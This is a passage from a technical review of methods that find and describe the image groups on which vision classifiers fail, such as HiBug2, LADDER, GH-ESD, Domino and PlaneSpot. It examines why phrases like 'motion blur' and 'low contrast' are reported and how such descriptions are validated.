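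HiBug2 can also guess at error slices that the validation images don't cover. One procedure replaces one tag in a known error slice with the most similar tag for the same attribute. Another asks GPT for tag combinations likely to cause errors, without telling it anything about the classifier. For bear classification, performance fell by 7.6% on the slices found by replacing tags and by 18.4% on those GPT suggested. For object detection, the drops were 64.6% and 18.0%. A language model's general expectations can therefore help find error slices before anyone has looked at the errors.

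### Hypotheses from captions and reports

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, use written descriptions to get ideas that a tag list might lack. LADDER takes the images of one class and separates those the classifier got right from those it got wrong. It maps the classifier's own vectors into a joint image-text embedding and subtracts the average of the wrong images from the average of the right ones:

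$$\Delta=\bar z_{\text{right}}-\bar z_{\text{wrong}}.$$

The difference $\Delta$ points towards whatever is more typical of images the classifier gets right. LADDER then retrieves the captions or report sentences whose vectors best match $\Delta$, 200 for everyday photographs and 100 for medical images. A language model receives only these sentences and proposes attributes the classifier may depend on. For each attribute, it writes several test sentences that describe the attribute in different settings.

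LADDER averages the vectors of the test sentences and scores every image of the class against the average. It treats images that score below a threshold as lacking the attribute. If the error rate among these images exceeds the rate for the whole class by at least ten points, they form an error slice. Unlike PRIME, LADDER can therefore describe a failure by a missing attribute.

For pneumothorax, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes (drains), and the language model proposed them as an attribute. The reports containing these sentences came from a different collection than the X-rays, so LADDER didn't need a report for each X-ray. The classifier's accuracy was about 98% on pneumothorax X-rays that scored as having a tube and 31% on those that scored as lacking one.

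These figures could overstate the gap that a radiologist's labels would show, because LADDER scores the images from the classifier's own vectors. A film with a tube that barely registered in those vectors could count as a film without one, and the classifier is also likely to miss the disease on such a film. In their comparison of ways to correct such failures, Ghosh and colleagues report a performance of 60.3% for an ordinary classifier on pneumothorax patients without tubes, about twice the 31%. Differences in the test could also explain the discrepancy.

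A sentence can describe relations that separate tags can't. In an artificial dataset, every training image of one class had a yellow box to the left of a red one, and LADDER recovered this arrangement from the captions. The language model can also use records that accompany the images. For a breast cancer classifier, doing so revealed a 19.5-point accuracy gap between patients aged 70 or over and the rest.

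LADDER depends on having suitable text. For everyday photographs, descriptions from a vision-language model worked about as well as the captions, but for chest X-rays, real radiology reports worked better than generated ones.

VisDiff, which Dunlap and colleagues published in 2024 as *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, describes how any two sets of images differ. It captions a sample from each set and asks a language model to propose differences from the captions. It then scores every image against each proposal with CLIP, and ranks the proposals by how well the scores separate the two sets. To study a classifier, a developer can compare the images it misclassified with those it classified correctly.

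A phrase can separate the errors from the correct answers well without describing a group with low accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 100 images wrong and 10,000 right, and "at night" describes 80% of the errors and 20% of the correct answers. The phrase separates the two sets well, with an AUC of 0.8. But the night images include 80 errors and 2,000 correct answers, so the classifier is still 96% accurate on them. A developer should therefore also measure accuracy on the images that each phrase describes.

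Liu and colleagues also take their words from medical reports, but only after grouping the images, so their method belongs with Domino. They join the vectors of the X-ray, its report and a short text version of its metadata, and run Domino's mixture model on the result. For each error slice, they pick the words more prominent in its text than in the text of correctly classified cases from the same class.

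The team trained small networks with three kinds of planted failure and repeated each experiment 100 times. For a false correlation between pneumothorax labels and medical devices, precision at 10 was 0.57 with images alone and 0.64 with images and metadata. For rare side-view films, it was 0.62 with images alone and 0.91 with metadata alone, but the metadata recorded the view directly. In the third experiment, the team gave wrong labels to some front-to-back films, and the most distinctive word was "portable". Portable machines usually take front-to-back films, so the word led to the right films but did not name the planted condition.

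### Testing a classifier on sentences

All these methods still need images that show the failure. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) introduced DrML, which doesn't need such images if the classifier takes CLIP vectors as input. To estimate how such a classifier would perform on ducks in a forest, DrML generates sentences about ducks in a forest and gives the classifier their CLIP vectors in place of image vectors.

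One obstacle is that CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions of the space. The offset between the regions is nearly constant, so subtracting the average image vector from each image vector and the average text vector from each text vector largely removes it. With this correction, a classifier for 80 kinds of object gave the same answer for an image and its caption 98.4% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a randomly initialised classifier reached 86.4% without the correction.

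DrML worked well on a classifier of water birds and land birds that had learned to rely on backgrounds. It predicted 33% accuracy for water birds on land (the actual figure was 32%) and 70% for land birds on water (actually 65%). But it also predicted failures that did not occur. It predicted that a classifier of coloured shapes would be 50% accurate on pink triangles and 57% accurate on red ones, but the classifier was about 99% accurate on real images of both. A developer therefore needs some real images to confirm a predicted failure. Zhang and colleagues add that DrML has difficulty with low-level visual properties that are hard to put in words, such as texture.

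### Checking a hypothesis object by object

If a detector misses one of ten cars in a picture, marking the whole picture as an error doesn't show which car it missed. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests hypotheses about individual objects, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". The method is designed for detection and for segmentation, in which a model outlines each object.

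Some hypotheses come from a language model that knows only the task. Others come from captions of regions in the dataset's own images, which a language model condenses into recurring conditions. A vision-language model then looks at each object, or at a region where the detector made an error, and answers whether the hypothesis holds. GH-ESD turns the answer into a score

$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}},$$

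where $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no". The score is near 1 if the model strongly prefers "yes".

GH-ESD then checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. It keeps the objects with scores above 0.5, sorts them, slides a window along the list, and fits a line to the errors within each window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. "Suitcases that will not close" passed this test, while "very distant cars" failed because the errors followed no consistent trend.

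The test uses only the steepest window, which may contain as few as five objects, so a slope could pass by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation, which measures whether errors tend to rise with the score across objects, and corrected for testing many hypotheses. This method performed about as well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the steepest-window test.

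For the evaluation, three researchers examined the errors of several models on over 12,000 images and defined 42 error slices, half for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices. On detection, GH-ESD reached a precision at 10 of 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2. GH-ESD produced 102 slices, of which 74% matched a researcher's slice in meaning, and covered 90% of the researchers' slices. HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices, of which 36% matched, and covered 71% of the researchers' slices. A language model judged the matches. The team had replaced all errors outside the defined slices with correct answers, so the data had less noise than in ordinary use.

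### Using concepts inside the classifier

In the methods so far, a second model supplies the descriptions, and its words may not correspond to anything the classifier uses. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying concept bottleneck models. These classifiers first estimate whether named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", are present in an image, then choose the label from those estimates alone.

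CB-SLICE combines the two orders, since people choose the concepts in advance but the method still clusters the errors. It first looks for concepts that strongly affect the labels of misclassified images. If $\hat c_i$ is the estimated probability that concept $i$ is present and $\hat y$ is the resulting distribution over labels, the concept's influence is

$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\Vert\,\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\Vert\,\hat y).$$

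Here $\hat y_{c_i=0}$ and $\hat y_{c_i=1}$ are the distributions with the concept set to "absent" or "present", and $D$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the distribution moves. CB-SLICE groups the misclassified images by their values on the most influential concepts. It describes each group with the concepts that, if changed, would most affect which images belong to it.

One group contained land birds that the classifier had mistaken for water birds. CB-SLICE found that the classifier had also wrongly marked these birds as "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. A Domino-style description might attribute the errors to the water in the background, but the classifier labeled about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In another test, where the classifier added two handwritten digits, CB-SLICE found a group in which the classifier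 had read the right-hand 3 as a 2.

Changing a concept inside the model gives better evidence about the model's reasoning than a caption does, but it doesn't show which property of the picture made the model misestimate the concept. CB-SLICE also needs a concept bottleneck model and a complete list of concepts. The main list for the bird experiment was 112 attributes of birds' bodies, so it couldn't have described a failure on blurry photos.

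*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) looks for concepts without naming them in advance. It predicts whether CLIP will misclassify a particular image, so it returns a warning for each image and no slices. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites CLIP's internal vectors as a list of 49,152 features, only a few of which are active at once. A small network then uses the 300 most active features in each image to predict whether CLIP's answer is right.

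The AUC for telling errors from correct answers was 0.94 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and 0.81 on ImageNet. To interpret a feature, Ma and colleagues look at the ten images that activate it most. Of the 1,000 features most often active on correctly classified images, 703 were specific to particular classes. On ordinary misclassified images the number fell to 586, and more of the features were shared across classes. The team calls the shared features "ambiguous or style-related", but identifies them by the variety of class labels among the ten images, so a shared feature doesn't have to represent blur, low contrast or any other recognisable style.

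### Missing words, wrong tags and too many groups

Methods that start from words miss any failure that isn't on their list of attributes. HiBug's list for pose estimation included hair colour and eye colour but nothing about image quality, so it could not have reported blur. HiBug2 can, because it prompts for attributes of the whole image. Neither is likely to find groups like the ones Halimi and colleagues found by measuring the balance of coarse and fine detail in chest X-rays, unless someone first describes that balance in words.

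A language model's suggestions also reflect what people already expect to be difficult. In the GH-ESD experiment, hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge reached a precision at 10 of 0.62, those drawn from the dataset reached 0.21, and the two combined reached 0.73. General knowledge may have done so well partly because researchers could recognise and name the target slices.

Tagging errors distort a group's measured accuracy even when the right word is on the list. Suppose a test set has 50 boats at night, on which a classifier is 50% accurate, and 950 boats by day, on which it is 95% accurate. A tagger marks 40 of the night pictures and 40 of the day pictures as "night". The classifier is correct on 20 + 38 = 58 of these 80 pictures, so its accuracy at night appears to be 72.5% rather than 50%. The tagger mislabeled only 4% of the day pictures, but day pictures are so common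 that these errors make up half the marked group. Chen and colleagues argue that occasional tagging errors in HiBug2 rarely change a slice's average, which is reasonable for common properties but less so for rare ones.

The tagger and the classifier may also fail on the same pictures. For example, neither may be able to make out a boat in a dark photo. If the tagger answers "not visible" when asked for the boat's colour, "colour not visible" will look like a failing group, although the boat's colour doesn't cause the errors.

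Inconsistent tags can split a group. HiBug's values for age included "young", "teens" and "12", so similar pictures could end up in three groups, each too small to attract attention.

Using more words and longer combinations reduces the risk of missing a failure, but it gives a person more groups to read, some of which will look bad by chance. HiBug2's detection experiment produced 3,666 slices, made up of 183 single attributes, 713 pairs and 2,770 triples, so about three quarters of the reading came from allowing a third attribute. PRIME shortens the list by requiring every tag to matter, and GH-ESD shortens it further by testing whole sentences.

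### Compared with grouping first

Rezaei and colleagues argue that distance in CLIP's space is a poor guide to which images share a description. They compared random pairs of celebrity portraits with pairs that shared at least five recorded attributes. In 34% of cases, the pair with shared attributes was farther apart. This is a problem for clustering, although two portraits can share five of their 40 attributes and still differ in many others.

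Direct comparisons don't show that starting from words always works better. Konforti and colleagues ran Domino and HiBug2 on ordinary neural networks with known error slices, and measured the precision at 10:

| Dataset | Domino | HiBug2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Birds with misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds) | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Celebrity portraits (CelebA) | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors (MetaShift) | 0.75 | 0.40 |
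| Sums of two handwritten digits (MNIST-Sum) | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Domino did better on two datasets, and HiBug2 had a higher average on the digits, where Domino's results varied widely between runs. The GH-ESD paper also compares methods that start from words with methods that group images first, using image classifiers. On its hardest dataset, the two methods that start from words, GH-ESD and LADDER, scored 0.69 and 0.54, while FACTS, which groups first, scored 0.62.

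The results also depend heavily on the set-up. On Waterbirds, the GH-ESD paper reports a perfect score of 1.00 for Domino, while Konforti and colleagues report 0.53. Part of the difference may be because Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, in which birds on the wrong background are rare.

Whether a developer should start from words or group images first depends partly on what they already know. If they have a list of plausible conditions and a reliable way to tag images with them, starting from words gives an accuracy for each condition that can be compared across classifiers. Grouping first is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, since a cluster can reveal a pattern that no list contains. A developer can also combine the two by using clusters to suggest words, then tagging every image with those words, whether or not the classifier got it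 right. Similarly, LADDER compares correctly and incorrectly classified images before asking a language model for hypotheses.

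## Which conditions get reported, and why are blur and low contrast among them?

Whether a method starts from groups of images or from words, the conditions it reports fall into four rough kinds. Some describe the object's appearance, such as the white teddy bears that ResNet-18 took for polar bears. For models that estimate people's poses, Chen and colleagues found that errors were common on people who were lying down, wearing black clothes or crossing their legs. Other conditions describe the setting, such as car interiors, zoo fences and birds away from grass. Lighting and weather are also common. The object detector that Yu and colleagues examined failed on night scenes, and *Discovering Interpretable Failure Modes of Vision Language Models* treats a failure as a combination of facts about a scene, such as the weather and how close a pedestrian is. The rest concern image quality, including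 blur, noise, resolution, exposure and contrast.

The kinds of conditions overlap. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) describes one cluster of dog photos as "snow, overcast, centered, occluded, low-contrast", which mixes weather, composition and image quality.

Image-quality phrases are unusual because they describe the photograph rather than what it shows. A picture of anything can be blurred, so "blurry" can come up for any class.

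### How uncertain images become sentences

Most earlier work scored how well a method grouped images but judged the phrases by eye. *What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) scored the phrases themselves. Its method takes a trained model, a set of images and a long list of sentences, and returns the sentences that describe where the model does badly. It doesn't need the correct labels.

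The method starts by splitting the images according to the model's confidence, usually measured by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. Images whose entropy is more than a fifth of a standard deviation above the average are "hard", those more than a fifth below it are "easy", and the method ignores the rest. A model can be confident and wrong, so the hard images are not exactly the ones it misclassifies.

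The method then embeds the images with OpenCLIP, clusters the hard and easy images separately (usually into 15 clusters each), and averages the vectors in each cluster. It pairs every hard cluster with the most similar easy one. For example, a hard cluster of streets at night might be paired with an easy cluster of streets by day. Both contain roads and cars, so these are unlikely to explain the difficulty.

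Csurka and colleagues compare four rules for choosing the sentences. Suppose a hard cluster and its easy partner have these cosine similarities to three sentences:

| Sentence | Hard cluster | Easy cluster | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| with vehicle on the road | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| taken at night | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| with motion blur | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

If each rule may keep one sentence, they choose as follows:

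- *TopS* ignores the easy cluster and keeps the sentence closest to the hard one, "with vehicle on the road".
- *SetDiff* first removes every sentence that also fits the easy cluster, meaning that its similarity exceeds 0.25. This removes the vehicle, and the closest remaining sentence is "taken at night".
- *PDiff* keeps the sentence with the largest difference, "with motion blur". It resembles Domino's subtraction, with the easy cluster in place of the class average.
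- *FPDiff* also ranks by difference, but only among sentences whose similarity to the hard cluster exceeds 0.25. Motion blur scores 0.22, so FPDiff returns "taken at night".

PDiff can therefore return a sentence that fits the hard cluster poorly if it fits the easy cluster even worse. In the experiments, each rule kept three sentences per hard cluster.

### Which sentences count as true

To score the rules, Csurka and colleagues needed a list of correct answers. Let $S$ be the full list of sentences, $\omega_s$ the model's average performance on the images that sentence $s$ describes, and $\omega_{\text{avg}}$ its average over all images. The truth set is

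$$S^*_\beta=\{\,s\in S:\ \omega_s<\omega_{\text{avg}}-\beta\,\}.$$

A sentence counts as true if the model's average score on the images it describes is below the model's overall average by more than a margin $\beta$. The default margin is a fifth of the standard deviation of the model's scores. If the scores average 70 points with a standard deviation of 15, the images described must average below 67. This three-point gap is a milder requirement than Domino's ten points.

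The definition also requires knowing which images each sentence describes. Where no such labels existed, the team asked two vision-language models, LLaVA and OFA, a yes-or-no question about every image, and accepted the sentence as describing the image only if both answered yes. They checked this procedure against human labels for 74 kinds of object in road scenes. It missed 62% of the image-object pairs in which the object was present, and wrongly accepted 9.5% of those in which it was absent.

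The check didn't cover blur or contrast. If LLaVA and OFA agree only on severe blur, the score for "with motion blur" leaves out milder cases.

Four metrics compare a rule's output with the truth set:

- The *average hardness ratio* is the share of returned sentences that are true, averaged over the hard clusters.
- The *average coverage ratio* is the share of a cluster's images that its returned sentences describe, averaged in the same way.
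- The *true positive rate* is the share of all true sentences that the rule returns for at least one cluster.
- The *Jaccard index* divides the number of sentences that are both true and returned by the number that are either.

If 20 sentences are true and a rule returns 30 distinct sentences, 10 of them true, the true positive rate is 10/20 = 0.5 and the Jaccard index is 10/40 = 0.25.

The hardness ratio can be high even when the sentences don't fit their clusters. "With underexposure" can be true of the dataset as a whole and still count as a success when a rule attaches it to a cluster of well-lit pictures. The coverage ratio is meant to detect such cases.

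### Blur, contrast and fog on the road

Csurka and colleagues report the most detailed results, for a segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to a category such as road or car. The model was trained on Cityscapes, a set of photos taken in 50 European cities by day in clear weather. They tested it on WildDash 2, a collection of difficult road scenes, on the India Driving Dataset (IDD), and on ACDC, which covers fog, rain, snow and night. They scored it by how much its regions overlapped with the correct ones. They also wrote 148 sentences about road scenes, driving conditions and image quality.

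For six of these sentences, the table gives the verdict of the truth set and the number of rules, out of four, that returned the sentence:

| Sentence | WildDash 2 | IDD | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| taken at night | true, 4 | true, 3 | true, 1 |
| with motion blur | true, 3 | true, 2 | true, 1 |
| with low contrast | true, 0 | false, 2 | false, 1 |
| with underexposure | false, 2 | false, 0 | true, 1 |
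| taken in a foggy weather | true, 1 | true, 0 | false, 4 |
| taken in a rainy weather | true, 3 | true, 0 | false, 3 |

Motion blur is true on all three datasets, and at least one rule finds it each time. Low contrast is true only on WildDash 2, where no rule returns it, and false on the other two, where rules do. (The paper isn't quite consistent here, because one of its example clusters shows SetDiff returning "low contrast" on WildDash 2.) On this evidence, a developer who sees low contrast reported learns almost nothing about whether the model does worse on low-contrast pictures.

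On ACDC, SetDiff returned "with low contrast" for a cluster that PDiff and FPDiff described as foggy. Fog lowers contrast, so both descriptions may refer to the same haze. But SetDiff's sentences on ACDC applied to only 25% of the images in their clusters on average, so "with low contrast" may fit few of the images in this cluster.

All four rules returned fog on ACDC and three returned rain, but both sentences missed the margin for counting as true. Csurka and colleagues say that they missed it only slightly and could count as less severe mistakes. Whether a sentence counts as true also depends on what else is in the dataset. Suppose a model scores 70 in clear weather, 55 in fog and 35 at night. In a dataset that is 80% clear, 10% foggy and 10% night, the average is 65 and fog falls 10 points below it. In a dataset split evenly between fog and night, the average is 45 and fog is 10 points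 above it. "Foggy" is therefore true only in the first dataset, even though the model performs equally badly in fog in both. ACDC is a collection of adverse conditions, which is probably why fog is false there and true on the other two datasets.

The comparison with easy clusters helped on some datasets and hurt on others. On WildDash 2, the hardness ratio was 0.71 for PDiff and FPDiff, compared with 0.40 for TopS. On IDD, it was 0.38 for SetDiff but only 0.02 for TopS, which mostly described ordinary content such as rickshaws and traffic. On ACDC, TopS was best at 0.44, and the other rules scored between 0.24 and 0.31. Many of the easy clusters in ACDC also showed night scenes, so the comparison cancelled "taken at night", which was one of the true answers.

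Csurka and colleagues then repeated the ACDC experiment, splitting the images by the model's actual scores instead of its confidence. The hardness ratios of PDiff, SetDiff and FPDiff rose to between 0.67 and 0.71, and these rules now found the night sentences but no longer returned motion blur or underexposure. Blur may therefore have described the images the model was unsure about better than those it scored worst on.

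### Guitars, keyboards and bathtubs

For ordinary classification, the team examined three standard ImageNet-trained networks one class at a time. The hard images for a class were those in the class that the classifier missed and those from other classes that it wrongly assigned to it. Of the 1,417 sentences in the list, 1,000 named the classes, and the rest described places, weather, the type of image and its quality, including blur, noise and compression.

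The blur result comes from the class "acoustic guitar", where one hard cluster for the network EfficientNet-B1 showed people holding guitars on a stage. TopS returned "stage indoor" and "arena performance", among others. PDiff returned "with motion blur", "blurry image" and "stage outdoor", and FPDiff ranked "blurry image" first. Concert photographers often shoot moving performers in dim light, so the stage and the blur are likely to occur together. The performer's arms may also hide part of the guitar. All these descriptions could be accurate, but they would suggest quite different remedies.

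The phrase "with low contrast" appeared for computer keyboards that another network, ViT-B-16, failed to recognise. SetDiff listed it first, but FPDiff listed it after "rule" and "hardware store", which makes the choice less convincing. For missed churches, the phrases included "taken in a dim weather" and "taken at dusk".

Blur was also reported where it explained little. For a hard cluster in the bathtub class, TopS returned "blurry image" and "taken in dressing room", while FPDiff returned "taken in promenade", "taken in street" and "stage outdoor". Csurka and colleagues use this cluster as an example of groups that mix missed objects with false alarms. In such groups, the sentences fit some of the images but don't give the reason for the errors.

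Across all ImageNet classes, the hardness ratio was between 0.13 and 0.24 for every combination of rule and network, so at least three quarters of the returned sentences were false on average. TopS, which makes no comparison with easy images, did slightly better than the other rules. Comparing with easy images worked better on NICO++, a dataset in which each class usually appears in one setting, such as mammals among rocks. When the whole dataset was analysed at once, the hardness ratio was between 0.40 and 0.51 for PDiff and between 0.20 and 0.29 for TopS. NICO++ also has real labels for which sentences apply to which images, so its truth set doesn't rely on LLaVA and OFA.

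### Why the quality phrases keep coming back

Blur and low contrast get reported partly because someone put them on the list of candidate conditions. Csurka and colleagues ran the same segmentation model on the same WildDash 2 images with three lists. For one hard cluster, their own list gave "tunnel", "light reflection on the road" and "motion blur". A list made from the dataset's object labels gave "tunnel", "streetlight" and "dashcammount". A list of 1,016 sentences that GPT-3.5 had written about weather, vehicles, objects, times of day and roads gave "tunnel", "underwater tunnel" and "underpass". Tunnels came up with all three lists, but blur came up only with the list that included it.

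Methods that use a language model to propose conditions can have the same bias. The prompt for GH-ESD, by Zhang and colleagues, lists image quality, environmental conditions and camera conditions as topics to cover. HiBug2 also covers image quality. Chen and colleagues based HiBug2's categories partly on interviews with engineers, and they include low resolution, hidden objects and very small objects among the inherent difficulties of a task. "Blur" is a candidate partly because engineers already expect it to cause trouble.

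The engineers may be right. The best evidence in these results that blur matters is that motion blur held true on all three driving datasets, which come from different places and cover different conditions. A model trained only on clear daytime photos could plausibly struggle with blurred ones. But this is still a pattern in collected photos, and the evidence from deliberately blurring pictures is separate.

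For low contrast, a weakness in the embedding is a more likely explanation. A rule can choose the right sentence only if low-contrast pictures lie closer to the phrase "low contrast" than other pictures do. CLIP learned from captions, which seldom mention a photo's contrast. Poor image quality can also disturb the rest of the embedding. *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression* (2023) tested CLIP as a classifier on CIFAR-10's small pictures and found that its precision fell as JPEG compression increased, for every CLIP image network tested. A method built on CLIP may therefore be least reliable when describing the lowest-quality pictures.

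In newer work, Alblas and colleagues adapted Domino's approach by subtracting each class's average vector, clustering what remained, and giving GPT-5 mini a collage of ten images from each cluster to describe in five words or phrases. In one experiment, they altered every dog photo with motion blur, artificial snow, artificial rain, or one of two kinds of blacked-out area. The classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 38%, though this figure combines all five alterations.

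The altered images formed three clusters that closely matched the type of alteration, regardless of its strength. The blurred photos shared a cluster with one kind of blacked-out photo, and that cluster's description included both "cropped" and "blur". The embedding evidently captures blur when it is artificial and affects a large share of the images. The description also included "indoor", which didn't consistently match the pictures when the team looked at them.

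The results were less encouraging on real footage. Alblas and colleagues clustered 289 pictures of military vehicles taken from three videos of the war in Ukraine. The classifier was only 44% accurate on one cluster of 57 pictures, almost all from the video with the poorest image quality. GPT-5 mini described this cluster as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", without mentioning the poor quality, which they call obvious. The clustering had grouped the poor-quality pictures together, so the failure was in the naming step. Shrinking ten pictures into one collage may have made their low resolution harder to notice.

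"Low-contrast" and "motion-blur" both appeared in the description of a cluster of 15 vehicle images, all of which the classifier got right. "Low-contrast" also described the snowy dog photos, on which accuracy was 94%, above the overall 90%. The method clusters correct and incorrect predictions together, and GPT-5 mini then names whatever the pictures in a cluster have in common, whether or not it is related to the errors.

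The last explanation is that quality phrases are generic enough to fit almost anything. When Alblas and colleagues combined three collections of military vehicles, they got 22 clusters whose descriptions kept repeating "low resolution", "small", "low contrast" and "occluded". A phrase that fits most clusters doesn't help distinguish the ones where the classifier fails.

Csurka and colleagues' comparison with an easy cluster should remove generic phrases, but it uses only the nearest easy cluster, so the same phrase can still appear for several classes. In the ImageNet examples, SetDiff returned "thumbnail image" for guitars, golden retrievers, rock crabs, microwaves and water snakes. PDiff returned "SD generated image" for both rock crabs and microwaves. "SD" presumably means Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, and ImageNet's photos are about a decade older, so the phrase can't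 correctly describe the pictures or explain the errors.

"Motion blur" is more likely than "low contrast" to describe real failures, at least for the road-scene model. "Low contrast" looks more like a phrase that lies near many clusters and is chosen when nothing more specific fits.

### True sentences that don't name the cause

A sentence can also enter the truth set because of a confounder, such as the darkness that often accompanies blur.

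Suppose a dataset has 800 driving scenes by day, on which a model scores 80, and 200 at night, on which it scores 60. Blur makes no difference to this model. But 100 of the night scenes are blurred, compared with 80 of the day scenes, because cameras use longer exposures in the dark. The overall average is 76. The 180 blurred scenes average

$$\frac{100\times 60+80\times 80}{180}\approx 68.9,$$

about seven points lower. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin is three points and "with motion blur" enters the truth set. A method that returns it gets full credit, although sharpening every picture would leave the score unchanged.

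The real datasets could easily contain this pattern. The night condition was true wherever the motion blur condition was, and the example cluster described as "motion blur" on WildDash 2 was also described as "tunnel". A shared cause such as darkness would make both sentences true in every dataset, so agreement across the three datasets doesn't rule out such a cause.

The within-class comparison that Liu and colleagues use has the same weakness, since a blurred night scene still counts as evidence against blur.

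One partial improvement is to record several conditions for each image and estimate their effects together. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) does this for photos taken by blind and low-vision people, which are often blurred, badly framed and badly exposed at once. The photos are labeled for each of these problems, and the analysis estimates each problem's separate effect on CLIP's performance. By contrast, the truth set of Csurka and colleagues scores each sentence alone, so a photo that is both dark and blurred lowers the scores of both the sentence about darkness and the sentence about blur.

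## Do the descriptions hold up on new images?

A developer needs to know that a classifier does worse on blurry pictures before asking whether blur causes its errors. Researchers have tested descriptions of such weaknesses in two ways. Some give a classifier a known weakness and check whether a method finds it. Others collect images that fit a described weakness and measure the classifier's accuracy on them.

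### Finding planted slices

Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) introduced the first large benchmark, with 1,235 test cases. Each had a dataset, a classifier and at least one slice on which the classifier was known to do badly. The data were celebrity portraits, ImageNet photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The team created rare slices by cutting one kind of image to between 1% and 10% of its class. They created correlation slices by choosing data in which the label had a correlation of between 0.2 and 0.8 with another property. They created noisy-label slices by giving wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of one kind of image.

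Some of the classifiers were networks trained on these data. Such networks can have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding one. The team therefore also simulated classifiers whose errors outside the planted slice were random.

Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It also tested its descriptions on natural images. Out of thousands of phrases, Domino ranked the slice's name or a synonym first in 41.0% of cases with a correlation slice, 39.0% with noisy labels and 34.7% with a rare slice. The name was among the top ten in 55.4%, 48.7% and 57.4% of cases, respectively. So even when a real weakness existed, Domino's first choice usually didn't name it.

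A much simpler method did better on correlation slices. It groups images by the cells of the confusion matrix, the table of true labels against predicted labels, so all missed birds form one group and all false alarms another. If a classifier relies on sky to recognise birds, most of its false alarms are probably pictures of empty sky, so that group is already close to the planted slice. On rare and noisy-label slices in natural images, however, Domino's mixture model had an average precision at 10 of 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method.

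Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, also wanted to count false discoveries, which requires knowing every weakness the classifier has. Their benchmark, SpotCheck, generates pictures of simple shapes and trains a network to detect whether a square is present. It plants weaknesses by mislabeling the training images in chosen slices, such as pictures with both a square and a circle. The network therefore gets nearly every test image in those slices wrong, and about 99% of the other images right.

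The same paper introduced a slice discovery method called PlaneSpot. Like Spotlight, it starts from each image's vector in the classifier's last hidden layer. It compresses each vector to two numbers, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and fits a mixture model to the result. It ranks the groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, so large groups with high error rates come first.

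On 100 of these synthetic cases, PlaneSpot found 88% of the planted slices on average, Spotlight 79% and Domino 64%. For each method, between 2% and 9% of the reported groups matched no planted slice. On photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, PlaneSpot found 48%, Domino 38% and Spotlight 14%, even though Plumb and colleagues had relaxed the criteria for counting a slice as found. The methods did worse when a classifier had several weaknesses, and they often merged two planted slices into one group.

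The low rate of false discoveries is weak evidence about ordinary classifiers. In SpotCheck, nearly every error belongs to a planted slice, so a method that collects errors has few chances to make a false discovery. The network also fails on almost every image in a planted slice, so any ten errors from the slice are typical of it. In ordinary data, a method can collect errors from a kind of image that the classifier usually gets right.

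### Testing people's descriptions of real errors

The same four researchers then ran a study without planted slices, *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023). They trained a small network, ResNet-18, to detect objects in COCO photographs and studied its failures on airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each of these five kinds of object, they took the top four groups from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot, and four random samples of errors as a baseline, for a total of 60 slices.

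Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw 12 slices, with up to 20 images per slice and red borders around the errors. For each slice, they wrote one description of where the model does badly, such as "broccoli on pizza", and selected the images that fitted it. Three students described each slice, for a total of 180 descriptions.

To test a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank other images of the same object by their similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched the description, without knowing which method had produced the slice or whether the model had failed on the images. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the hypotheses and dropped the rest. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was more than 20 points below its accuracy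 on the 100 images closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli".

By this test, 73% of the hypotheses from Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% of those from PlaneSpot's and 35% of those from random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The 35% means that people can find some real weaknesses just by browsing mistakes.

The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers chose the images, as they found when they repeated the analysis in two other ways:

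| Images that fit the description | Comparison images | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors | All |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Most similar to the description | Most similar to the object's name | 73% | 49% | 35% | 51% |
| Most similar to the description | All images of the object | 53% | 41% | 20% | 37% |
| More similar to the description than to the object's name | All images of the object | 89% | 67% | 48% | 68% |

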